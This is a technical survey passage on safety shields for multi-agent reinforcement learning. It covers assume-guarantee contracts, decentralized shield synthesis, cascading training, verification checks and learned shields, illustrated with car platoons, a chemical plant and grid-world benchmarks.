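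For teams, the third constraint in the SAT encoding has the same purpose as Kim and colleagues' check. If some observation would leave an agent without an action, synthesis produces no shield. Yang and Yoshida's program can produce a shield that fails later, but PRISM can compute the highest possible probability of failure in advance. The designer should accept only a shield for which that probability is zero, unless the team has a fallback that is safe in combination with everything the other shields allow. If it has one, Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting both the collision rate and how often the system uses the fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is of little use.

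## Letting each agent rely on promises made by the others

Splitting a joint shield requires computing it first. A designer can avoid this by computing each agent's shield separately, but every agent must then be safe whatever its teammates do. In the earlier example, where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) is unsafe, neither agent may choose 1.

Together, these shields are more cautious than necessary, because agent 1's shield doesn't account for the fact that agent 2 will never play 1. If the designer computes agent 2's shield first and treats "agent 2 never plays 1" as a promise, agent 1 can safely play either number. The team can then reach (1, 0), its best joint action, and agent 2 is no more restricted than before.

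Letting each agent rely on the others' promises is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to prove concurrent programs correct part by part, and Brorholt and colleagues brought it to shielding. They put the agents in a fixed order, and each agent relies only on promises made by agents before it. Adalat and colleagues let all the agents rely on each other's promises.

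### Shields computed from what each agent sees

In Brorholt and colleagues' method, each agent sees some of the state variables, and the designer builds a small local model from these variables alone. The local model has a transition between two observations whenever the full model has a transition between any two states that match them. The local model therefore allows the hidden variables to have any value and the teammates to take any action.

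An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Suppose each agent in the example sees only its own number, which starts at 0. If one safe match were enough, the observation 1 would count as safe because (1, 0) is safe. Both shields would then allow 1, and the team could end up in the unsafe state (1, 1).

If every agent has a local shield of this kind, the shields together keep the team safe. The size of each game depends on how much the agent sees, not on how many teammates it has. However, such shields often don't exist.

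### Why a car needs a promise from the car behind it

The main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and an agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes its car's speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20, so cars can reverse. Car i sees its own speed vᵢ, the speed vᵢ₊₁ of the car in front and the distance dᵢ between them. All distances must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Two cars that collide are damaged and stop.

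The obvious local rule for car i is 0 < dᵢ < 200. With three cars, car 1 can follow this rule because there is nothing behind it. Car 2 can't, because car 1 might hit it and leave it stuck, and car 3 could then reverse into it or drive more than 200 metres away. Showing car 2 the distance to car 1 would not help, because car 2 can't always avoid a crash it sees coming.

A promise from car 1 solves the problem:

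| Car | Sees | Relies on | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (back) | v₁, v₂, d₁ | nothing | 0 < d₁ < 200 |
| 2 | v₂, v₃, d₂ | car 1's promise | 0 < d₂ < 200 |
| 3 (front) | driven by the environment | – | – |

Car 1's promise includes never hitting car 2, so the designer can remove that crash from car 2's local model. Car 2 then has a winning strategy. For example, suppose cars 2 and 3 both drive at 10 metres per second. In the worst case, car 3 brakes every second until it is reversing at full speed. Car 2 chooses one action now and can brake from the next second on. This is how much the gap shrinks before their speeds match again:

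| Car 2's action now | Loss of distance |
|---|---|
| brake | 0 m |
| coast | 20 m |
| accelerate | 42 m |

The shield therefore allows car 2 to coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres, and to accelerate only if the gap is more than 42 metres. Without car 1's promise, the shield could not allow any action at any distance.

Each car can avoid the car in front but not the one behind, so the car at the back has to make the first promise. Human drivers divide responsibility in the same way.

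### The proof rule

Let φᵢ be the set of states that agent i promises the team will never leave, and write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". The rule is:

if ⟨φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁⟩ agent i ⟨φᵢ⟩ for every i, then the whole team guarantees φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φₙ without any assumption.

To check the condition for agent i, the designer removes from the full model every joint action that the most permissive shield for the earlier promises would block. The designer then projects the remaining model onto the variables agent i sees and solves an ordinary safety game on the result.

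The proof is by induction on the order of the agents. Agent 1's shield enforces φ₁ whatever the other agents do. Suppose the first i − 1 shields enforce φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁. The most permissive shield removes as little behaviour as possible, so the model for agent i includes every behaviour that the actual shields allow. Agent i's shield enforces φᵢ against everything in the model, and therefore against everything that can actually occur.

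The designer can apply the rule using a coarser local model, as long as the model contains all the behaviour that is still possible under the earlier promises. Applying the rule literally would require computing a shield for all those promises on the full state space, which the designer wanted to avoid. In the line of cars, the designer only has to leave collisions from behind out of the local model.

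### Training the agents one after another

The promises also make it possible to train the agents separately, which Brorholt and colleagues call cascading learning. Agent i depends on agent j if a change in j's policy can change the probability of what i observes. Car 2 depends on car 3, whose speed it sees. It would also depend on car 1 if car 1 could hit it, but car 1's shield rules this out. The dependencies therefore run in only one direction, and training can follow them:

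1. Pick an agent that depends on no untrained agent.
2. Train it to minimize its own cost. Agents that are still untrained choose at random among the actions their shields allow.
3. Fix its policy and continue with the next agent.

In the line of cars, training goes from front to back, the reverse of the order in which the cars make their promises. If some agents depend on each other in a loop, the algorithm stops with an error.

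Each agent learns a small task in a stable environment. The agents it depends on already have their final policies, and the others can't affect what it sees, so its observations during training have the same distribution as after deployment.

If every training run finds the unique best policy for its agent, the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of policies lowers one agent's cost without raising another's. Suppose several agents switch to other policies. The first of them in the training order would do worse, because the agents it depends on have not switched and its original policy was the unique best response to them.

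However, a Pareto-optimal result can have a total cost far above the minimum. Suppose the leader has two options. The first costs the leader 10 and the follower 100, while the second costs them 11 and 50. Cascading learning trains the leader first, so the leader minimizes its own cost and picks the first option, for a total of 110 instead of 61. This is Pareto optimal because the second option would cost the leader 1 more. If both options cost the leader 10, it might still pick the first, which would not be Pareto optimal. The theorem excludes such ties by assuming that the best policy is unique.

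### Ten cars and a chemical plant

Brorholt and colleagues first compared how long the shields took to compute. For three cars with the full range of distances, they stopped computing a centralized shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, the centralized shield took 78 minutes and the decentralized one took 3 seconds. For the full range, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and it was enough for a line of ten cars because they all follow the same rules.

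The cost in the learning experiments was the sum of the distances between the cars over 100 seconds, so the agents had to follow as closely as was safe. MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, ran without a shield but with a penalty for unsafe states. Dividing each cost by nine agents and 100 seconds gives the average gap:

| Method | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 71,871 | 80 m |
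| One learner for all cars, with shields | slightly better than random | just under 80 m |
| Cascading learning, with shields | as low as 26,435 | 29 m |
| MAPPO without shields, best policy | 16,854 | 19 m |

MAPPO's best policy beat cascading learning by driving very close and risking a crash. In many runs, MAPPO's cost was still above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly because of penalties. The single learner used the same shields as the cascading agents, so its poor result comes from having to choose among the joint actions of nine cars. The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because both the learning method and the shield differ. Running MAPPO with the shields would have separated the two effects.

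The plant has ten production units that supply each other and two consumers. Each unit has a tank and can open or close three inflows, but it can't stop the outflow to others. No tank may reach 50 litres, and tanks 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run dry. Unit 9 can't keep its tank from running dry alone, because its one external supplier can't cover two outflows to its consumer. The designers therefore made every unit promise not to run dry. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other unit's promise, units 4 and 5 rely on the promises of units 1 to 3, and so on down to units 9 and 10.

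These promises are stricter than the original rule, which allowed the first eight tanks to run dry. In return, the shields took less than a second to compute. The units differ only in whether they have one outflow or two, so two shields were enough for all ten.

Here the agents had to minimize what they spent on external supplies. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents. Enforcing safety didn't worsen performance in this case, although the promises ruled out some harmless behaviour.

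### When no agent can go first

Some promises can't be put in order because they depend on each other. Suppose two robots carry a plank, and each promises that they will stay exactly two cells apart. Neither robot can keep this promise alone, because the other might move away.

Letting each robot rely on the other's promise without further checks would be a mistake. Both robots promise to keep the same distance between them, so "if robot 2 keeps the distance, robot 1 keeps the distance" is true whatever robot 1 does. The same statement with the robots exchanged is also always true, so the two together don't stop the robots from walking apart. Brorholt and colleagues use a fixed order to avoid this circular reasoning.

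Adalat and colleagues instead check all the promises together. Their contract is a tuple (φ₁, …, φₙ) with one temporal-logic safety formula per agent. The designer translates each formula into an automaton and combines them with the environment model. A combined state x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ) records the environment state s and the state of every automaton. For a set W of combined states, let

T(W) = { x : no promise is broken in x, and some non-empty Cartesian set of joint actions leads from x only to states in W }.

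The designer starts with all combined states and applies T until the set no longer changes. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set W with T(W) = W. A contract is certified if

- the promises together imply the team's safety rule, and
- the initial state lies in W.

For each x in W, the designer stores one suitable Cartesian set R(x), and agent i's shield allows its part of that set.

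As with a centralized shield, the proof is by induction over time. The team starts in W. Every agent chooses from its part of R(x), so each joint action is in R(x) and leads only to states in W. All the promises hold in every state in W, so the promises and the team's rule hold forever.

The agents rely only on the promises having held so far, not on the conclusion being proved, and the check on R(x) covers every combination of choices they can make in the current step. For the plank, R(x) could require both robots to stay or both to move right, but it could not let each robot choose between staying and moving right. In 1981, Misra and Chandy used induction over time to justify circular promises, according to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on checking computer networks.

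The induction works because a safety promise is always broken at a definite step, which isn't true of a promise that something will eventually happen. If two robots each promise to leave their loading bay eventually, provided the other does too, both can stay forever without breaking their promises. As Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) note in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, mutual contracts are not in general a sound proof rule for temporal-logic goals. Their method requires each agent to keep its guarantee unconditionally, and only the agent's private goal may depend on the other agent's guarantee.

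#### What certification computes

A single joint action is already a Cartesian set, so T keeps exactly the states in which at least one joint action leads back into W, as in an ordinary joint safety game in which the team has to keep all the promises. Requiring Cartesian sets therefore never causes certification to fail, and only limits the agents' choices afterwards.

When several Cartesian sets are possible, Adalat and colleagues pick the one that leaves the agents the most individual actions in total, breaking ties by the number of joint actions, with more preferred. For two diagonally adjacent agents on an open grid, this rule finds the 16 joint actions that the greedy splitting algorithm can miss.

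In the example with (1, 1), a contract can determine whether agent 1 or agent 2 chooses freely. The best joint action, (1, 0), remains available if agent 2 promises never to play 1, but not if agent 1 makes that promise.

### Pressure Plate

In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, a runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door is open only while another agent, a holder, stands on its plate. The safety rule is that, until someone reaches the goal, a runner who is in a doorway or past it must have an open route back.

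A runner that must be safe whatever the holders do can never enter a doorway, because a holder might step off its plate. The runner then never reaches the goal. The certified contract gives each agent one promise:

- Holder 0 never abandons plate 0 before someone reaches the goal.
- Holder 1 does the same for plate 1.
- The runner always keeps a route back.

The runner can now go through an open door, because its shield no longer has to guard against a holder leaving. The runner doesn't need a message from the holders to do this.

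The paper uses this example to introduce mutual contracts, but the promises in the example are not circular. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, so the holders can promise first and the runner last. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered rule would also cover this example, provided each agent sees what it needs.

### Choosing a contract by its reward

Certified contracts are all safe, but they may lead to very different rewards. Before training, Adalat and colleagues build candidate contracts from short formulas, go through them in a fixed order, and store the certified ones in a library. During training, a multi-armed bandit (an algorithm that learns which of several options yields the highest reward) selects contracts from this library.

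The agents train with one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the bandit records the team's average return. After every block, it multiplies all earlier counts and scores by 0.95, because the agents keep learning and old results become less relevant. It tries each contract once and then picks the one with the highest value of

μ(C) + β √( log(1 + max(1, N)) / N(C) ),

where μ(C) is the contract's discounted average return, N(C) its discounted number of blocks and N the sum of these numbers over all contracts. The second term is a bonus for contracts that the agents haven't used recently.

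With a large library, this bonus can outweigh the reward. Once N has settled near 20, a contract that the agents used for one block and then not for the next 100 has a bonus of about 23 points if β = 1, while a train in the railway environment can earn only about a dozen points per episode. With hundreds of contracts, such a bandit would keep retrying ones with low rewards. Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 in one environment to avoid this.

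The agents can safely change contracts only between episodes, when the team restarts in a state that the new contract covers, and they must all change together. Suppose agent 1 still uses the contract in which agent 2 promised never to play 1, while agent 2 has switched to the one in which agent 1 made that promise. Both may then play 1, resulting in (1, 1). The agents therefore have to communicate between blocks during training, but not while they act or after training, when the contract stays fixed.

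#### Recovering the best safe policy

Adalat and colleagues prove that the best policy available under the library is as good as the best safe policy for the whole team if at least one certified contract allows that safe policy. This is true almost by definition, so the result's value depends on whether the library contains such a contract. One exists in principle if the formulas can refer to the agents' actions and the designer allows long enough formulas, because a contract can prescribe the best joint action in every state. But to write that contract, the designer would already have to know those actions.

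The theorem says nothing about whether the agents will find this policy, and the bandit has no convergence guarantee here.

### Experiments in six environments

The experiments covered six environments and 15 algorithm variants. Eight variants had no shield, although three of them used penalties or constraints to discourage violations. Five had ordinary shields, and two had contract shields. Each ran three times for a million steps.

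| Environment | Safety rule | Candidates | Certified | Ordinary per-agent shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | the runner keeps a route back | 2 | 1 | none |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | empty robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | none |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | none |
| Flatland (trains) | no train is ever deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | exists |
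| Level-Based Foraging | no failed attempt to lift food | 4,097 | 390 | exists |
| Car Platoon | gaps stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | exists |

In three environments, no per-agent shield can enforce the chosen rule whatever the teammates do. In Connector, for example, an agent can't force a teammate off its reserved route. The researchers therefore gave the runner in Pressure Plate a stricter shield that kept it away from all doorways, and they left out the ordinary per-agent shields in the other two environments.

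Even where an ordinary shield exists, it may prevent the agents from doing their task. In the foraging environment, two agents must lift an item in the same step, and an attempt by one alone breaks the rule. An ordinary shield can never let its agent lift, because the other agent might not cooperate. A contract shield can require both agents to lift in the same step.

Adalat and colleagues report that agents with contract shields earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary shields wherever both kinds of shield could run, and that their rewards approached those of a single learner with a centralized shield. The reward curves are averages over three runs, which is enough to show large differences but not small ones.

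The experiments do not include a shield made by splitting a centralized one, as in the 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues. If the agents see the full state, such shields should exist in all six environments, including the three with no ordinary per-agent shield, because a certified contract implies that a safe joint strategy exists. A comparison would have shown whether the promises and the bandit lead to higher rewards than a single good split. Without it, the results mainly show that agents do better when their shields can account for their teammates' restrictions.

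### Where the promises come from

Brorholt and colleagues have the designer write the promises by hand. They call finding these promises "an art" and suggest a trial-and-error search as future work. For the cars, the promises were the parts of the original rule. For the plant, someone had to notice that tanks 1 to 8 must not run dry either.

The library of Adalat and colleagues automates only part of this. The search combines statements such as "holder 0 has not abandoned its plate" or "this robot gives way in the queue", which the designers had to define for each environment. In Pressure Plate, the search considered only two candidates, so the result is little evidence of whether it can discover useful promises. In four of the other environments, the number of candidates is one more than the limit the researchers had set, which suggests that the search stopped before trying everything. Very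 few of the certified contracts require more than the original rule: two in Flatland, none in RWARE and one in each of the others.

Anand and colleagues compute promises automatically for two agents. In their factory example, one robot has to collect material from a cell where another robot might stay forever. The algorithm works out what the first robot needs from the second and adds this to the second robot's task. It then does the same with the roles swapped, and repeats until the requirements are compatible. It always finishes, and it finds a contract whenever the two robots can reach their goals together. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the game graph, but this graph records the positions of both robots, and the method assumes that they take turns.

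### What the designer has to compute and the agents have to see

Promises let Brorholt and colleagues solve games whose size depends only on what one agent sees, and they covered ten cars with 6.5 seconds of computation. Adalat and colleagues still need the joint state space for every candidate they certify. Their version of the platoon has three cars, speeds between 0 and 2 metres per second and gaps of up to 20 metres. They report that contract shields added no noticeable time to training, which took about an hour per run, but this excludes the time to build the library.

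Certification also requires a finite model that preserves every outcome and every statement that matters for the promises. For Pressure Plate, the model must track everyone's position, which doors the runner has just crossed, and whether the holders have kept to their plates.

Finally, each agent must be able to work out which actions its shield allows, which in general depends on the full combined state, including the teammates' positions and the states of their automata. Adalat and colleagues state this requirement as a separate condition, but certification doesn't check it, so a contract can be certified even though the agents would need messages to use it. If an agent sees only part of the map, the designer has to check that, for every observation history, the same actions are allowed in all the states the agent can't tell apart. The local shields of Brorholt and colleagues meet this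 condition automatically, because the designer computes them from the agent's own observations.

### Promises about probabilities

Contracts can also guarantee a probability of success instead of absolute safety. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) train a controller for each component on the assumption that its neighbours keep their contracts. They combine the components' success probabilities into a lower bound on the whole system's probability of success.

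*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) breaks a team task into subtasks, each with a contract that sets a time limit and a required probability of success. If each of five consecutive subtasks succeeds at least 98 percent of the time from every state in which it can begin, the whole sequence succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. Any agent that meets a subtask's contract can take over that subtask. In a maze where chess pieces press plates to open gates, the algorithm reassigned several plates during training when the piece it first chose performed poorly.

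The teams completed every final test episode in three environments with five training runs each, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But the success probabilities were estimates from practice runs, not proven bounds, and the team worked on one subtask at a time while uninvolved agents stayed out of the way. These contracts help a team finish its task but don't block unsafe actions along the way.

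### When an agent breaks its promise

Like any decentralized shield, a contract protects the whole team only while every agent follows its own part. But with ordered promises, a failure affects only some of the team. If car 5's shield fails in a line of ten cars, cars 1 to 4 still keep their distances, because none of them relied on car 5. Car 6 and the cars in front of it lose their guarantee, since car 5 might push them into one another.

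With mutual promises, one agent's failure can invalidate the guarantee for all of them, because the proof requires every agent to choose from R(x) at every step. In Pressure Plate, a holder that leaves its plate can trap the runner even though the runner's shield is working correctly. A designer who expects individual agents to fail should therefore use ordered promises where possible and put the least reliable agents last.

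## Checking a shielded team before relying on it

A safety proof for a team applies to a particular model, a set of starting states and agents that all follow their shields. A correctly computed shield can still allow a collision if the real team differs from any of these. Five checks apply to every design that computes its shields from a model:

| Check | How a fault shows |
|---|---|
| 1. The abstraction covers every real transition | the logs contain a transition that the abstraction rules out |
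| 2. Every starting state lies in the winning region | a violation or an empty list of actions soon after the start |
| 3. Every agent obeys its own shield, and all shields come from the same synthesis run | a collision although each agent's log shows only allowed actions |
| 4. All agents read their labels and act in the same time step | different agents' logs show different labels for the same step |
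| 5. Every reachable observation leaves an action | a shield returns an empty list, or the program crashes |

The abstraction deserves the most time. For their 2022 experiments, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their abstractions that contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones, even though the environments were small. Melcer and colleagues (2024) list the conditions that an abstraction has to meet. Let ς(s) be the abstract state that stands for the real state s. Then:

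- If the team can start in s, ς(s) must be a starting state of the abstraction.
- If joint action a can lead from s to s′, the abstraction must have a transition from ς(s) to ς(s′) under a.
- If an agent can observe o in s, the abstraction must allow the simplified version of o in ς(s).
- If s is a violation, ς(s) must count as one too.

For a small environment, a program can build the abstraction by copying all the transitions and dropping the probabilities and rewards. The result automatically meets these conditions. For a large environment, the designer has to decide what to leave out. In the corridor, for example, an abstraction that includes only distance and ignores the walls breaks the second condition.

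The designer should check that the team starts in the winning region, a condition that is easy to overlook. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, consider only runs that start there, and state this just once, in their definitions. A car that starts at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind a parked one, will hit it whatever its shield does. The designer should repeat this check for every way a shield can restart during operation, because its internal state must then match the real situation.

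The third check also covers incompatibility between valid shields from different synthesis runs, which can't be detected by inspecting one agent alone. When blue is directly to the left of orange, one run of the splitting algorithm may let orange move freely and make blue give way, while another may do the reverse. If each agent receives the shield that gives it the right of way, both may advance and collide. Giving each synthesis run an identifier, which the agents compare before they start, prevents this.

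Timing faults can be just as hard to see. Suppose blue's distance reading is one step old. At d = −2, blue moves right and orange stays, so d becomes −1. Blue still reads −2, so its shield allows another move to the right, and blue runs into orange.

The fifth check matters because software may mishandle an empty list of allowed actions. A pre-posed shield sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest, which is impossible if every action is forbidden. The check that Kim and colleagues run before deployment also works for shields with memory, such as one that stops a robot from going in loops.

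### Searching the assembled system

The designer can test the finished shields without trusting the program that produced them. A separate program combines the shields with the model and looks for a fault that the agents could reach. Each state of this combined system consists of the model's state and the internal state of every shield. Beginning with all possible starting states, the program does the following for each state it reaches:

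1. Report a violation if the safety rule forbids the state.
2. For every combination of observations that the agents may receive there, look up each agent's allowed actions. Report a shield failure if any agent has none.
3. Form every joint action that the agents could choose from these sets. Report an error if the model has no next state for one of them.
4. Add all possible next states that the search has not yet visited.

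The search ends because the system is finite. If it finds no fault, then in the model no policy can make the team break the rule or get stuck. If it finds one, the path from the start to the faulty state is an example the designer can replay.

Step 3 is stricter than a search for deadlocks, which are states where no joint action is possible. If only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are possible, the system isn't deadlocked, but agents that choose independently may pick (0, 0). Melcer and colleagues therefore require every combination to be possible.

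They also warn that a synthesis tool may contain bugs, and their published pseudocode for centralized shields has two gaps. It keeps an action if none of the action's possible next states is unsafe, so an action with no next state passes. It also rejects a starting state only if no allowed action remains there, so two agents that start in the same cell would pass as long as they can move apart. Neither gap matters if every action is possible everywhere and all starting states are safe. In other environments, the search would find both gaps at once.

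Yang and Yoshida use PRISM for a similar check, which covers all policies. Such a check can't detect errors in the model, because the shields and the checker both rely on that model.

The search is simpler than synthesis because the shields have already fixed what the agents may do, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, the line of ten cars has more than 10³² joint states. Three cars have about 162 million, which a search can cover. The designer could search the states of the last three cars, letting the first of the three do anything, and rely on the proof rule for the others.

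### What test runs can add

Counting violations in test runs is a weak way to establish safety. If a team breaks the rule in a share p of episodes, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability is about 5 percent when p is 3 percent. A hundred clean episodes therefore only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3 percent. For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n:

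| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Even these limits hold only if the episodes are independent. If the team always starts in the same state and both the agents and the environment are deterministic, all the episodes are identical and count as one. Episodes from one trained team also give no information about a team trained with another random seed. Nor do 100 episodes without a violation show that a shield was running, because some teams without shields also had no violations in 100 episodes in the 2022 tests by Melcer and colleagues.

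Test runs are much more useful for checking the model. At every step, the designer can record the old label, the joint action and the new label, and check whether the abstraction allows this transition. A single mismatch proves that the abstraction is incomplete, even if no safety violation occurred. In the corridor, suppose blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 3 and both move left. The wall stops blue, so d changes from −2 to −1, but an abstraction without walls only allows d to stay at −2. The designer can see this mismatch in the log even though the agents don't collide.

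These runs have to use the real system or a simulator built separately from the abstraction, because a simulator with the same transition rules as the shield repeats their errors. The runs should also include unusual situations, such as agents pressed against walls or moving at top speed. In a simulator, where collisions do no harm, unshielded agents that act randomly can reach many situations that a trained team avoids.

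### What to report besides violations

If the shields on the grid maps allow only "stay", the team never reaches its targets, but the search still finds no violation or shield failure, and the team passes any number of test episodes.

A team can also learn to stand still under a permissive shield if the penalty for violations is too high, as Melcer (2025) notes in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*. The shield then never has to intervene, which looks like a sign of good training. A report on a shielded team should therefore include several measures:

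| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of episodes in which the team completes its task | a team that is safe because it does nothing |
| Return, with its spread over training runs | what the shield costs, and whether a few bad runs explain it |
| Number of allowed joint actions, listed separately for agents that are close together | how much freedom remains where the agents need to coordinate |
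| Interventions per agent | an agent that always gives way, or a policy that depends on the shield |
| Shield failures | situations in which an agent has no allowed action |

Without the first of these measures, the more cautious process of Yang and Yoshida, which kept its agents almost motionless, would look perfect.

### How large the published tests are

| Tests by | Learning or acting agents | State | Domain |
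|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | 2 and 4 | grid cells; positions rounded to 0.1 | path-finding, navigation |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 on grids, up to 12 particles | grid cells; positions and velocities | path-finding, navigation |
| Melcer and colleagues (2022) | 2 | grid cells, partly with momentum | path-finding |
| Melcer and colleagues (2024) | 2 | the same, partly with limited sight | path-finding |
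| Brorholt and colleagues | 9 and 10 | discretized speeds, gaps and volumes | cars, chemical plant |
| Adalat and colleagues | 3 in Pressure Plate | mostly grid cells | six benchmarks, including warehouse robots and trains |
| Yang and Yoshida | 2 and 3 | grids of up to 5 by 5 cells | path-finding |

All these tests ran in simulation, so they give little information about noisy sensors, slipping wheels or computers that miss a time step. On physical robots, these problems could invalidate the abstraction or the shared timing. Könighofer and colleagues describe the use of shielded learning in robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps.

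The tests also provide little information about teammates that don't follow the protocol. If the designer knows about such a teammate, the shield can treat it as part of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a delivery drone and a second drone modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded drone never collided in five training runs and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues treat the front car of the platoon in the same way.

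This worst-case assumption can be too strong. If orange is an outsider in the six-cell corridor, it can drive blue back to the wall and then into a collision, so blue has no winning region. The designer has to assume something about orange, for example that it never advances when next to blue. A shield for blue then exists, but it protects blue only while orange behaves that way.

### Learning a shield without a model

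Sometimes the designer has no model and no written safety rule, only a signal each time the team causes a violation. Melcer says a shield can then prevent violations only on a best-effort basis. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer and colleagues, presents a method for this case.

A neural network gives each action aᵢ of agent i in state s a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1. The agent's shield allows actions that score above 0.5. Each agent uses only its own scores, so the set of allowed joint actions is always the Cartesian product of the agents' individual sets of allowed actions.

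The difficulty is that the training data show only whether a joint action was safe, not which agent was at fault. The method therefore combines the individual scores into a joint one:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ),

where D is another learned function, which can depend on the whole joint action. Training moves F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for unsafe ones. F can never be lower than the lowest individual score. If F is low for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent must therefore have a low score for its part, and its shield forbids that action.

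In the example where two agents choose 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) is unsafe, the network could learn these values:

| Joint action | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Agent 1 may choose either number, and agent 2 must choose 0. The function D is needed for (0, 1), which is safe even though the shields exclude it. Without D, the data on (0, 1) would raise agent 2's score for 1, while the data on (1, 1) would lower it.

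D could also fit all the data by itself, and training would then do little to make the network allow each agent more than one action. An extra training term therefore lowers D wherever the individual scores are already high enough. The method also divides each agent's scores by that agent's highest score, so the agent's best action always scores 1 and its shield never returns an empty list.

#### What the experiments found

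Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents on the grid map ISR and in two small kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. They ran ten trials per setting and compared the learned shields with MAPPO alone and with MAPPO plus a large penalty for collisions.

With learned shields, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in all three settings. On ISR, where a collision ends the episode, agents first learned to collide at once to avoid losing a point at every step. The shield soon blocked this, and the shielded agents earned more reward than the others. In the kitchens, agents without shields still collided late in training, and those with the penalty learned no useful policy. The shielded agents there earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones.

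The remaining violations occurred earlier in training. Some are unavoidable, because the network can learn what is unsafe only by committing violations. The paper plots violations as average curves but doesn't give totals, and the curves for ISR are smoothed over 10,000 steps, so a rare late violation would be hard to see.

#### Why the guarantee no longer holds

The individual shields are guaranteed to be safe only if F is at most 0.5 for every unsafe joint action in every state. Training encourages this in the situations the agents have encountered, but nothing ensures it elsewhere. Without a model, the designer also can't check the remaining states.

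Rescaling the scores can also hide a shield failure. If no joint action is safe in some state, each agent's best action still scores 1, so the shields allow a violation without warning. Melcer and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every state has a safe joint action, which often isn't true for agents with momentum. They suggest the network could learn to treat actions leading to such states as unsafe, but leave this to future work. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state.

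A designer who uses a learned shield can replay every recorded violation and check that some agent's shield would now block it. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only mistakes the team has already made. Evidence about new situations comes from test runs with the finished shield, and the 3/n limit applies only if those runs resemble the conditions in which the team will work.
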